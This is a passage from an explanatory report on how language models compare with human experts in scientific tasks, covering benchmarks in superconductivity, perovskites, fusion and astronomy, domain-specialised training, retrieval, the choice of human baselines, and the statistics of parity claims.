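Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in SciPredict are from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and models have since improved a great deal on other scientific tests. It is uncertain how much of that improvement would carry over to predicting experimental results. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between their results and scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, so differences in exam scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in SciPredict results.

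Running newer models on the same 405 tasks would not settle the question, because they may have been trained on the papers. Each generation of models needs questions based on new papers, and good questions are expensive to write. SciPredict cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of experts' time, or about $830 and 18 hours per task. Luo and colleagues tried a cheaper method, in which GPT-4 altered 100 abstracts and people checked them. The results were similar to those on abstracts altered by neuroscientists, so new questions that ask for a choice between two abstracts are relatively easy to make. Open-ended prediction questions are closer to what a laboratory needs, but so far they have taken far more work to write.

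## How well do models answer in narrow research specialties?

A narrow research specialty, such as superconductivity in copper compounds or laser-driven fusion, has fewer papers for a model to learn from than a whole field. Papers also leave some of the specialty's knowledge unstated, and it can take years to learn which early experiments were misleading or why people gave up on an idea that still looks promising. Specialists may disagree about the basic explanation of what they study, so nobody can write a simple answer key, and very few people are qualified to mark the answers. A human baseline would require the same few people, and most evaluations in such specialties don't have one.

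### A panel of experts on superconductivity

Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but most do so only near absolute zero. In 1986 physicists discovered the cuprates, a family of copper-based ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures, up to about −140°C. Physicists have since published thousands of papers on the cuprates but still do not agree on why they superconduct at these temperatures.

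In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could answer a student's questions about the cuprates as well as a panel of experts would. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, but the models' answers date from December 2024.

Twelve experts wrote 67 questions and recommended 15 review articles. The researchers collected the papers that these reviews cite, added 28 newer papers and excluded the theoretical ones, which left 1,726 experimental papers. Four of the six systems, based on GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, could search the web. The other two retrieved information from the curated papers. One was Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions from documents the user supplies, and the other was a system the researchers built.

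Nine experts marked the written answers without knowing which system had produced them. They gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four criteria: balance between competing views, completeness, conciseness and supporting evidence.

*Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), Google's own account of the study, reports that the two systems with curated papers earned the highest overall scores. But most of the evidence for curation comes from NotebookLM, which clearly beat all four web systems on completeness, balance and evidence. The custom system was not significantly more complete than any web system. The published significance tests imply that it ranked below GPT-4o, Perplexity and Gemini on evidence, because its gap to NotebookLM is statistically much clearer than theirs. Guo and colleagues attribute the custom system's weaker results to its simple method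 of finding passages.

NotebookLM's instructions may also have helped. The researchers told it to summarise the major points of view and to prefer experimental results, both of which the rubric rewarded. They do not describe similar instructions for the web systems, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the papers from the effect of the instructions.

One question was about evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a composition at which the material would switch from one kind of order to another at absolute zero. Nobody can cool a sample that far, so physicists look for signs at higher temperatures. The panel listed ten, including a peak in the specific heat, electrical resistance that stays proportional to temperature even in extreme cold, and kinks in ultrasound measurements. The best answers covered only a few. NotebookLM's, for example, included the specific heat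 and the resistance but not the ultrasound.

The database contained papers on some of the missing points, but the systems mostly matched text, and those papers didn't use the words "quantum critical point". A specialist knows that the measurements in those papers bear on the question even if the papers don't state the connection.

All six systems did well on questions with a definite numerical answer but were worse at judging which claims were out of date. NotebookLM cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in some cuprates without mentioning later papers in its database that had overturned it. In the same answer, it said that neutron scattering had provided evidence about pairing that the technique cannot provide.

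Guo and colleagues conclude that the systems fell well short of expert level. However, the experts marked the test but did not take it, so the scores show how far the systems were from a standard that experts set, not whether an individual expert would have done better. A single specialist might also have left out several of the ten listed points, because the list pooled the knowledge of a panel and the prompt asked for a concise answer.

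Some of the experts have since noticed improvements in newer models. The panel would have to mark a new set of answers to measure these improvements, and its members have little time.

### Mapping a disagreement

A model can also help in a disputed specialty by showing who has supported which explanation and when, even if it doesn't settle the dispute. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried this for superconductivity as a whole in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* From about 180,000 publications dated 1950 to 2025, they kept the most-cited tenth from each year, almost 18,000 papers. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored how strongly each paper supported each of nine proposed mechanisms, from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive). It found some support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers.

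The resulting history looks familiar to physicists. In the early decades, most papers attributed superconductivity to crystal vibrations, which can bind electrons into pairs. After the discovery of the cuprates, support shifted towards magnetic fluctuations and strong repulsion between electrons. The model also linked magnetic fluctuations most strongly to neutron scattering, the standard way to observe them.

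Cheng and colleagues repeated the scoring on 50 random papers with reworded prompts, reworded abstracts and other OpenAI models. The overall pattern was stable, and the choice of model made the largest difference. But only about 30% of the papers in the full collection supported any mechanism, so a random 50 would include around 15 that did. The check also measures consistency, so it could miss a mistake that a model makes every time.

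A count of opinions also cannot decide which mechanism is right. The method does not fully separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretation of them, or citations that support earlier work from those that criticise it. Still, the task is more modest than the one Guo and colleagues set, because a model only has to recognise what an abstract supports, not notice that a paper matters to a question its authors never raised.

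### When specialists answer too

In a few narrow specialties, researchers have compared models with specialists' own work. The most recent comparison concerns perovskites, a family of crystals used to make cheap and efficient solar cells that tend to degrade. For *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* (2026), Chen, Wan and colleagues wrote 800 open-ended questions based on 446 studies. In one question, a surface treatment repairs more defects at higher doses, but the cell's electrical resistance also increases. The answerer has to suggest causes and choose measurements that would distinguish them.

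The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter model for the specialty, OpenPerov Flash. It scored 87.6 out of 100, while the best general model they tested, GLM-5.2, scored 83.3. Staff and students at Tsinghua University, where most of the team works, then rated 3,200 answers from four systems without knowing which system wrote each one. They also rated Flash highest.

The scores look high partly because the formula limits deductions. It averages three marks for an answer, then subtracts at most 20 points in total for unsupported claims and omissions, so an answer with an average of 90 cannot fall below 70.

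For a human baseline, the team wrote 80 questions about ten studies published after the model's training material. Half the questions described the experimental observations in some detail, and the rest gave only sparse information. Staff and students at the same university wrote answers with access to online resources, and volunteer experts marked all the answers blind. OpenPerov Pro is a version of Flash that revises its answers with retrieved evidence.

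| Questions | Specialists | OpenPerov Flash | OpenPerov Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed observations | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.2 |
| Sparse observations | 92.9 | 95.8 | 96.8 |

The models led the specialists by two to four points, which is close to parity. Ten studies are a small sample, and the specialists all came from one school. The team had also trained Flash on how to write this kind of answer, so some of its lead may come from presentation.

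Chen and colleagues tested one disagreement between OpenPerov and human experts in the laboratory. The experts wanted to use the sodium version of a molecule in a solar cell, while OpenPerov chose the potassium version. The potassium cells were more efficient, averaging 26.7% against 25.2% across 16 cells of each kind. The result is useful for solar cells, but it is weak evidence of the model's skill, because a random choice between the two versions would have been right half the time.

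Specialists did slightly better than models in headache medicine. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a short research review on one clinical question. Three older models, Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, wrote reviews on the same questions from retrieved abstracts. Each specialist then graded the reviews on five of the other questions without being told who wrote them.

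The specialists gave the human reviews and Sonnet's almost the same score for correctness, 9.14 and 9.12 out of 10. For usefulness, the human reviews scored 8.14 and Sonnet's 7.34. This gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but the study was so small that it could easily have missed a real difference. When comparing four reviews at a time, the specialists preferred the human one in 26 of 50 comparisons, twice as often as expected by chance. They valued its choice of references, drug doses and clinical judgement.

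A third kind of comparison tests whether a model behaves like one more expert on a panel. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) applies it to 24 papers about a virus that may cause breast cancer. Three specialists from a group of seven assessed each paper, as did four models that were given the paper. Adding GPT-5's answers to the specialists' did not lower agreement, so the researchers call the model indistinguishable from an expert.

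That standard is easier to meet when the experts themselves disagree. At least two of the three specialists gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but three people guessing among four options would do so 62.5% of the time. Corrected for chance, the specialists' agreement was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Fusion and astronomy

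Inertial confinement fusion compresses a small capsule of hydrogen fuel, usually with powerful lasers, until the nuclei fuse. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 250 questions written by fusion scientists. The questions are split fairly evenly among explanations, calculations, derivations and equations. Each model answered every question three times, closed-book, and three automated graders marked the answers.

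Claude Sonnet 5 came first with 69.2 out of 100, followed by Inkling Small with 65.9 and GPT-5.4 with 63.2. Calculations were the hardest question type for every model. The graders found a critical error, such as wrong units or an incorrect equation, in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the model.

Models did worse on fusion concepts than on the physics behind them. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.0 on fundamental physics and 55.0 on fusion concepts, and the next three models had similar gaps of 18 to 23 points. This resembles OmniMatBench, where models explained basic materials science better than manufacturing. There was no human baseline, so it is unclear whether the fusion questions were simply harder.

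The astronomy questions of Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, require less specialist knowledge. They come from the US astronomy olympiads of 2017 to 2026, and 204 of the 300 need no image. One asks how large an atom would be if gravity alone held an electron to a neutron. The solver sets the electron's angular momentum equal to ħ (Planck's constant divided by 2π) and balances gravity against the force needed for a circular orbit:

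- radius = ħ² / (G × M × m²), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the neutron's mass and m is the electron's

The answer is about 10²⁹ metres, over a hundred times the width of the observable universe.

GPT-5 marked each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong. GPT-5.5, without extra reasoning, earned 70.8% of the marks on the text-only questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 68.1%, and AstroSage 70B, a model trained for astronomy, earned 33.3%. Lama and colleagues give no scores for olympiad students. The problems have been public for up to nine years, so the models may have seen them in training.

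### Does training a model on a field help?

Like AstroSage, other science-specialised models have scored low. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), by Han, Zhang and colleagues, contains 1,116 questions about experimental images and data in chemistry, biology and materials science. Four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, while 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

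Han and colleagues suggest that specialised training teaches a model a field's terms and facts, but that their questions also require it to read images and reason from the evidence in them. They caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because the models also differ in size and general training. All four specialised models belong to one series, Intern-S, so their average may reflect that series more than specialisation.

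It is more informative to compare a specialised model with the model it was built from, or with a general one of similar size:

| Specialised model | Its score | Starting or similar model | Best general model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospero (fusion) | about 40 | about 30 | 69.2 |
| AstroSage 70B (astronomy) | 33.3 | 26.0 | 70.8 |
| OpenPerov Flash (perovskites) | 87.6 | 75.8 | 83.3 |

Each specialised model did better than its starting point or a similar model, but only OpenPerov overtook the best general model. OpenPerov also had the best starting point, a recent model already within eight points of that model. Prospero's starting point was almost 40 points behind, and training on 1.3 million scientific documents and a million practice answers closed only about a quarter of the gap.

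Smaller astronomy models did not consistently beat general models. AstroSage 8B scored eight points higher than the general model chosen for comparison, but that model scored only 1.7%, lower than a model an eighth of its size. Llama 3 8B Instruct, another general model of AstroSage's size, scored two points higher than AstroSage. A third specialised model, AstroLLaMA, scored almost four points lower than Llama 3 8B Instruct.

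The form of the training material can matter more than the amount. Chen and colleagues turned the same 4,035 perovskite articles into two sets of training data. Training on conventional questions and answers lowered the model's score from 75.8 to 71.5. Training on structured records, which linked each experiment to its controls, observations and interpretation, raised it to 82.3 with less than a third as much text.

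Even so, 82.3 is below GLM-5.2's score. OpenPerov took the lead only after further training on scientific instructions and answer style. The same team designed the training and the test, and both emphasise controls and competing explanations, so the model's advantage may be smaller on questions written by other perovskite researchers.

Specialised training can also reduce performance. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites evidence that it sometimes makes a model worse at predicting text from the field it is supposed to learn. While Radha and colleagues were training Prospero, the model's GPQA score fell because it left more and more questions unanswered. Broader training later reversed the drop.

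Adding specialist text earlier in training may work better. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares models that saw a small share of specialist text during their original training with models that saw it only at the end. In chemistry, the models that saw it early predicted specialist text better and lost less general knowledge. But few research groups can train a model from the start, and a model that predicts chemistry text better won't necessarily answer chemists' questions better.

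Radha and colleagues recommend testing existing models before paying for specialised training. They still see a case for specialised training when the data are private, because no general model will have learned from those data. Lama and colleagues add that a laboratory can run an open specialised model on its own computers and keep control of its data.

### When retrieval helps

Retrieval gives a model specialist papers without changing the model, so claims are easier to trace to their sources and new results are easier to add. In the fusion study, it helped the weaker model most. Gemma 4 improved from 34.7 to about 49, a larger gain than training gave Prospero. GPT-5.4 went from 63.2 to at most 64.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Radha and colleagues think a strong model may already have learned most of what the papers contain, although it would still need retrieval for new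 or unpublished results.

The benefit depends on finding the right papers. The 1,726 papers on cuprates came from reviews that experts had recommended, and most users have no such collection. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports that the best research agent, a model that searches for sources by itself, found only 53.7% of the primary references that experts had selected. Two other systems invented citations. *SpectraQuery* (2026) reports that an assistant for battery science often retrieved passages from just one or two papers, and that its answers were incomplete when important evidence was missing.

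A model's answer can get worse even when the papers it retrieves are relevant. When OpenPerov rewrote its perovskite answers from scratch using retrieved evidence, about a quarter of them gained at least five points, but almost as many lost at least five, and the average gain was 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues then had it keep its original answer and change only the passages that the new evidence could improve. Large losses fell to 0.5% of answers, and the average gain rose to 1.5 points.

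## How much does the result depend on which humans were tested?

A model can score far above people or slightly below them on the same test, depending on which people take it. In *Influence of structured output constraints*, Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026) gave 100 requests for hospital scans to several models and two radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty). For each request, the models and residents chose the type of scan, body part, contrast phase and urgency. GPT-5-Thinking got all four right in 76% of cases, the first-year resident in 19% and the third-year resident in 80%.

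### How well researchers document their baselines

Most language-model benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

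Existing human baselines are often weak. Wei and colleagues reviewed published baselines in 2025 and wrote a checklist for improving them. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the main faults found in that review as samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different sets of questions for people and models, and no measure of uncertainty. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collects human scores on AI benchmarks, Wei and colleagues judged existing baselines neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons.

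Testers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* should report who took the human test, how they recruited these people and how they got them to perform. They should also explain any difference between the human test and the model's.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. In one, the answerer picks a single correct option, and in the other, all the correct options. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the first and 44% on the second. The virologists took the second, harder version, so comparing their score with a model's score on the first makes the model look better than it should, perhaps by 15 points.

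### Seniority and specialty

Testing students instead of senior researchers usually favours the model. Medicine has the best evidence, because doctors have clear ranks and some studies test several ranks on the same questions. Takita and colleagues pooled 83 studies from 2018 to 2024 in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*. Models were about as accurate as non-expert doctors at diagnosis, but significantly less accurate than experts. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* gives the gap as 0.6 percentage points with non-experts and 15.8 with experts. The models are old, so the gap with experts has probably changed, but the 15-point difference between the two gaps comes from the choice of doctors.

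In *Large language models in radiology exams*, Atlanoğlu and Gedik (2026) compared four newer models with 18 residents and also found a difference by seniority. All four models and the third-year residents significantly outperformed the junior residents.

A qualification is only a rough guide to how someone will score. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection, a computer science PhD student scored 40% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, but either score could appear in a headline as "human performance".

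Some researchers would rather compare models with the general public. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Romero and colleagues want to rate questions by the share of the world's population that could answer them. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a question that one person in a thousand can answer would be level 3.

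These proposals suit claims about general ability, but they set a very low bar for specialist science. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, online workers scored 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The expert figure of 89.8% is the test makers' estimate, not a score anyone achieved.

A poor match between people's specialties and the questions also favours the model, which was trained on text about every subfield. This affected the two students in OmniMatBench and probably some of the experts in SciPredict. It also affected a mathematics competition that Epoch AI held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* About forty strong undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams and attempted 23 very hard problems. Sixteen came from four advanced areas, but no team had a specialist in all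 four.

Testers can also favour the humans by choosing questions that suit them. Epoch AI did this deliberately because it wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. It picked problems that needed little background or matched the expertise of the specialists who had signed up. That is a reasonable choice, but the resulting human score doesn't apply to the full benchmark.

### Time, pay and tools

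Short time limits favour models, which work much faster. The teams had four and a half hours for the 23 problems. Participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while OpenAI's o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each problem. Epoch AI thinks the teams might have done substantially better with more time. It points to related work on machine-learning tasks, in which people kept improving after models levelled off.

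Low pay probably favours models too, especially a flat fee that pays as much for a guess as for a correct answer. Epoch AI offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 to the winning teams and $150 to other participants. GPQA's experts earned bonuses for correct answers, while the biologists in ABC-Bench got a flat fee. None of these studies paid people different amounts for the same questions, so it is unclear how many points good pay adds to human scores.

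Access to the web and ordinary software generally helps people, and a comparison favours whichever side has these tools when the other does not. Unequal access is not always wrong, though. A closed-book test compares what people and models know, but a laboratory deciding whom to ask cares more about what each can do with its usual tools.

A human baseline means something different when the people tested can use AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people independently attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use a coding assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8. An AI agent using the same model scored below the stronger person on most tasks. This suggests that a capable person can add something to the model, but it doesn't show how well that person would have done without the assistant.

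People using AI do not always score as high as the AI alone. The first-year radiology resident improved from 19% to 65% with GPT-5's help, 11 points below GPT-5 alone. Some of that gain may have come from seeing the cases a second time. In a randomised trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

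### Average, best and pooled scores

Even after everyone has taken the test, researchers can still choose which human score to report. On Epoch AI's 23 problems, o4-mini solved about 22%. This is an old model, but the result shows how much the choice matters:

| Human score reported | Problems solved | Result for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest team | 13% | Ahead |
| Average team | 19% | Ahead |
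| Highest team | 26% | Behind |
| Solved by at least one team | 35% | Behind |

The average team score favours the model here because most teams lacked some of the specialists they needed. The pooled score corrects for that but favours people, since it gives them eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score on this set would be about 20 to 30%. The model solved five problems and the highest-scoring team solved six, so the model would have tied with that team if it had solved one more.

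Reporting the best person's score also favours humans, partly because the best score in any group includes some luck. Suppose five people each have a 58% chance of answering any question correctly. If they take a 100-question test, the highest scorer will get about 64 on average, although none of them is better than the others. To find out whether the highest scorer really is the best, testers would need to give that person a second set of questions.

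Beating the best person in a group is a harder test than beating a typical member. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. All three models tested beat the lowest-rated human reviewer on every criterion.

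The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. This may have helped the models if reviewers' later points tend to be weaker.

The same study suggests that pooling helps people more than models. Two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A second person therefore adds more new points than a second model, so the average person can trail a model even when a panel of people would beat it.

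### Why a non-significant difference is not parity

Researchers often call a model and a group of people comparable after finding no significant difference between them. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 125 questions from a Chinese exam on prenatal ultrasound to three models and two doctors. The senior doctor scored 89.6%, the models between 84.0% and 85.6%, and the less experienced doctor 80.0%. Tested together, the five scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.126), and the researchers described the models' overall accuracy as comparable to or approaching expert level.

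By that reasoning, the two doctors are also comparable, despite a gap of almost ten points. The p-value is the probability, about 13%, of seeing differences at least this large if all five were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a non-significant result can mean either that the difference is negligible or that the study was too small to detect it. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the 95% interval for the benefit of GPT-4 ran from −4 to 8 points, which rules out a large benefit but not a useful one of, say, 6 points.

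An equivalence test can tell these two situations apart. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two tests, one to check whether the data rule out a true difference larger than the margin in the model's favour, and one to check the same in the humans' favour. If the data rule out both, the scores are equivalent, which is what parity requires. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

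A non-inferiority test shows only that the model is not worse than people by more than the margin. It leaves open how much better the model might be, but users often don't need to know that. A chemist choosing an assistant, for example, has no reason to reject one for being more accurate than people.

No formula can determine the margin. Tomek and colleagues recommend choosing it by asking what difference would change a decision, and stating the answer prominently. For a science test, one option is to measure the gap in scores between first-year and final-year doctoral students and set the margin well below it.

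### How many questions a parity claim needs

Take an invented example. A model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly. A group of experts divide the same questions among themselves and get 58 right. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

- √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) = 0.069, or 6.9 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the model's lead is 4 points plus or minus 14. The experts could be as much as 10 points better, or the model as much as 18 points better. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is also far too wide to show that the two are within 5 points of each other.

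Reducing the uncertainty to plus or minus 5 points takes about 740 questions. If the scores stayed at 62% and 58%, the interval for the difference would run from −1 to 9 points. That would show non-inferiority with a 5-point margin, because the model would be very unlikely to be more than 5 points worse. It wouldn't show parity, since the model could be up to 9 points better.

Showing that a model and experts perform equally well takes many questions. If they were exactly equal, a study with 740 questions would have only about a one-in-four chance of passing an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. An 80% chance would take roughly 1,600 questions. If the model were really 4 points better, which is still inside the margin, an 80% chance would take almost 30,000.

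These numbers fall if the researchers compare answers question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparisons between models, and it also works for comparisons with people. Suppose in the invented example that the model and the experts got the same 48 questions right and the same 28 wrong, while the model alone got another 14 right and the experts alone got 10. Only those last 24 questions separate the two sides, and the uncertainty shrinks from 14 points to about 10. About 370 questions would then reduce it to 5 points.

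Pairing helps most when the same questions are hard for both sides. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates that 749 GPQA questions are enough to test whether a compressed model stays within 2 points of the original, because the two versions rarely differ on a question. People and models differ more often. In the BrainBench study, the correlation between a question's difficulty for a model and its difficulty for experts was only 0.15. At that correlation, pairing would reduce the 14 points in the example to about 12.5.

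Running the model several times also reduces the uncertainty in its score, but only the part that comes from randomness in its answers, not the part that comes from which questions happened to be on the test. In an illustration by Miller, with questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, four runs halve the variance of a model's score, and no number of runs could remove more than two-thirds of it.

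In the unpaired example, four runs would reduce the 14 points to about 12, and unlimited runs would reduce them to about 11. The experts' half of the uncertainty would remain, because people can't answer a question again as if for the first time.

### Two people on many questions

All these calculations treat the experts as fixed, so they show only how those particular people compare with the model. To make a claim about experts in general, the researchers also have to allow for differences between people, and adding more questions does not reduce the uncertainty from those differences.

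Suppose experts' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of two randomly chosen experts then has a standard error of 10 / √2, or about 7 points, even if each answers a million questions. That gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 14 points, the same as in the 100-question example. Reducing it to plus or minus 5 points would take about 16 experts.

In practice, the researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the people they tested, and two people are too few for a reliable estimate. If two experts scored 53% and 63%, the standard 95% interval for the average expert's score would be 58% plus or minus 64 points, which is wider than the whole scale from 0% to 100%.

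Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because a new type of scan may help some doctors more than others. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how many patients' scans a study would need in order to detect a modest difference in accuracy between two imaging methods:

| Doctors reading the scans | Patients needed |
|---|---|
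| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

At the top of the table, adding two doctors reduces the number of patients needed by well over a thousand, but the reduction is far smaller further down. A conclusion about only the five doctors in the study would need 126 patients instead of 213. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about doctors in general. With fewer, they advise limiting the claim to the people tested. The materials science comparison tested two students, so it too can support a claim about those two at most.

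Researchers can test more experts without paying for more answers. At GPQA's rate of almost $100 an hour and half an hour per question, 200 expert answers cost about $10,000, whether researchers buy 100 from each of two experts or 10 from each of twenty. If experts' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the uncertainty in the human average is about 15 points with two experts and 8 with twenty. Recruiting costs would offset some of this advantage, and the researchers would learn less about each expert.

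### When a small baseline is enough

Small baselines are worth having because they are cheap and a rough human score is much more informative than none. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although one of the expert scores came from the harder version of the virology test.

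Epoch AI likewise defends its competition as a way to put FrontierMath scores into context. Testing a few experts can also show whether a test is reasonable. If two careful specialists score 30%, the questions may be extremely hard or the answer key may be wrong, and the test makers should find out which before they publish.

Even a handful of people can support a claim that a model is ahead if its lead is much larger than the likely differences between experts. If three well-matched specialists score between 50% and 60% and a model scores 95%, testing more specialists is unlikely to reverse the order. A lead of three or four points over two people is too small to support such a claim.

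The people tested must also belong to the group the claim is about. The first-year radiology resident scored 57 points below GPT-5, far more than chance could explain, but that gap doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with experienced radiologists. Testing fifty more first-year residents would have measured the gap more precisely without making it any more relevant to experienced radiologists.

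## How much does the result depend on the questions and the marking?

The wording of a test, the way its makers chose the questions and the accuracy of the answer key can change the gap between models and people as much as the choice of who takes the test. Some of these effects favour either the models or the people, and others lower both scores, though not always equally.

### Answer options

When people don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question, they rule out the options that look wrong before guessing. The usual correction for guessing assumes that they pick at random from all the options. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test. Random guessing on the rest would bring the score to 55%, but ruling out two wrong options each time and guessing between the other two would bring it to 70%.

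Answer options can help both people and models, but the limited evidence suggests that they help models more. On SciPredict, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the experts almost disappeared on free-form questions.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. About a quarter of the questions have five or more options, and the rest require an exact short answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that models scored higher on the multiple-choice questions. Part of the difference may come from a looser entry rule for those questions. The makers rejected an exact-answer question if any of their test models solved it, but allowed one model to solve a multiple-choice question, since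 it might have guessed.

The best control is to give people and models the same questions with and without answer options. Sehwag and colleagues tried this with models, but a full comparison would also need experts' scores on both versions.

### Rewording and changed units

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Robustness of LLMs in Materials Science Q&A*, tested whether changes that leave the correct answer the same still affect a model's score. They used 113 multiple-choice questions that teachers at the University of Toronto had written for a first-year materials course, and altered them in five ways:

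- converting quantities into a mixture of units
- changing the order of the sentences
- replacing technical terms with synonyms
- adding text that had nothing to do with materials science
- adding materials science facts and numbers that the solver did not need

GPT-4o still scored above 80% on the easy questions after every change except mixed units. Mixed units and reordered sentences lowered its score more on harder questions, and unneeded facts lowered it too on the hardest ones. Unneeded facts lowered the older GPT-3.5's score the most, even on easy questions.

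GPT-4o unexpectedly did better on medium and hard questions when they contained unrelated text. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the text may have worked like a helpful prompt. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because there were only 34 hard questions and each was worth about three percentage points.

The study also briefly compares models with people, saying that people can recognise a concept behind different terms. But it gives scores only for models, and people would probably lose points on some of the altered questions too, since converting units by hand is a common source of mistakes. If models do lose more than people, a test in familiar textbook wording favours the models. Testers could check whether they do by giving several versions of each question to both models and people.

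Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Most models scored higher when told to act as a renowned professor of materials science and work step by step. Older models gained most, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length anyway, gained nothing on hard questions. Testers who try several prompts and report the best result give the model an advantage, unless they put as much effort into the instructions for people.

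Wang, Li and colleagues tested two models in the rewording trial. Both are now old and neither is a reasoning model, so current models may well perform better on reworded questions.

### Contamination

Models have an advantage over human experts if they saw the test questions in training, and testers can rarely rule this out once the questions are public. Some OmniMatBench problems still carry textbook labels such as "Example 4.5", so the models may have seen the worked solutions. The two PhD students could have had a similar advantage if they studied from the same books, but they can't have read nearly as many as the models.

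One way to test a model on questions it hasn't seen is to use only material newer than the model, as SciPredict did. Another is to keep some questions private, as Humanity's Last Exam does. A model that does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones has probably seen some of the public ones before. To find questions whose answers were easy to look up online, Humanity's Last Exam also checked which ones a model could answer with web search but not without it. Removing the easily searchable questions hardly changed the scores of leading models.

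A third option is to compare models with human work that was never published. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave the instructions for a 2016 statistics contest to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a coding model from OpenAI. Entrants had to write a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets that they could not see. The organisers never released the entries, so the model could not have learned to copy them.

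The model wrote 20 programs, and three failed to run. Eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranking human entries, but five made extreme errors, and none matched the best entries from teams of PhD-level statisticians. None used the family of methods that has consistently done best on such problems, although the model had been trained on publications that describe it.

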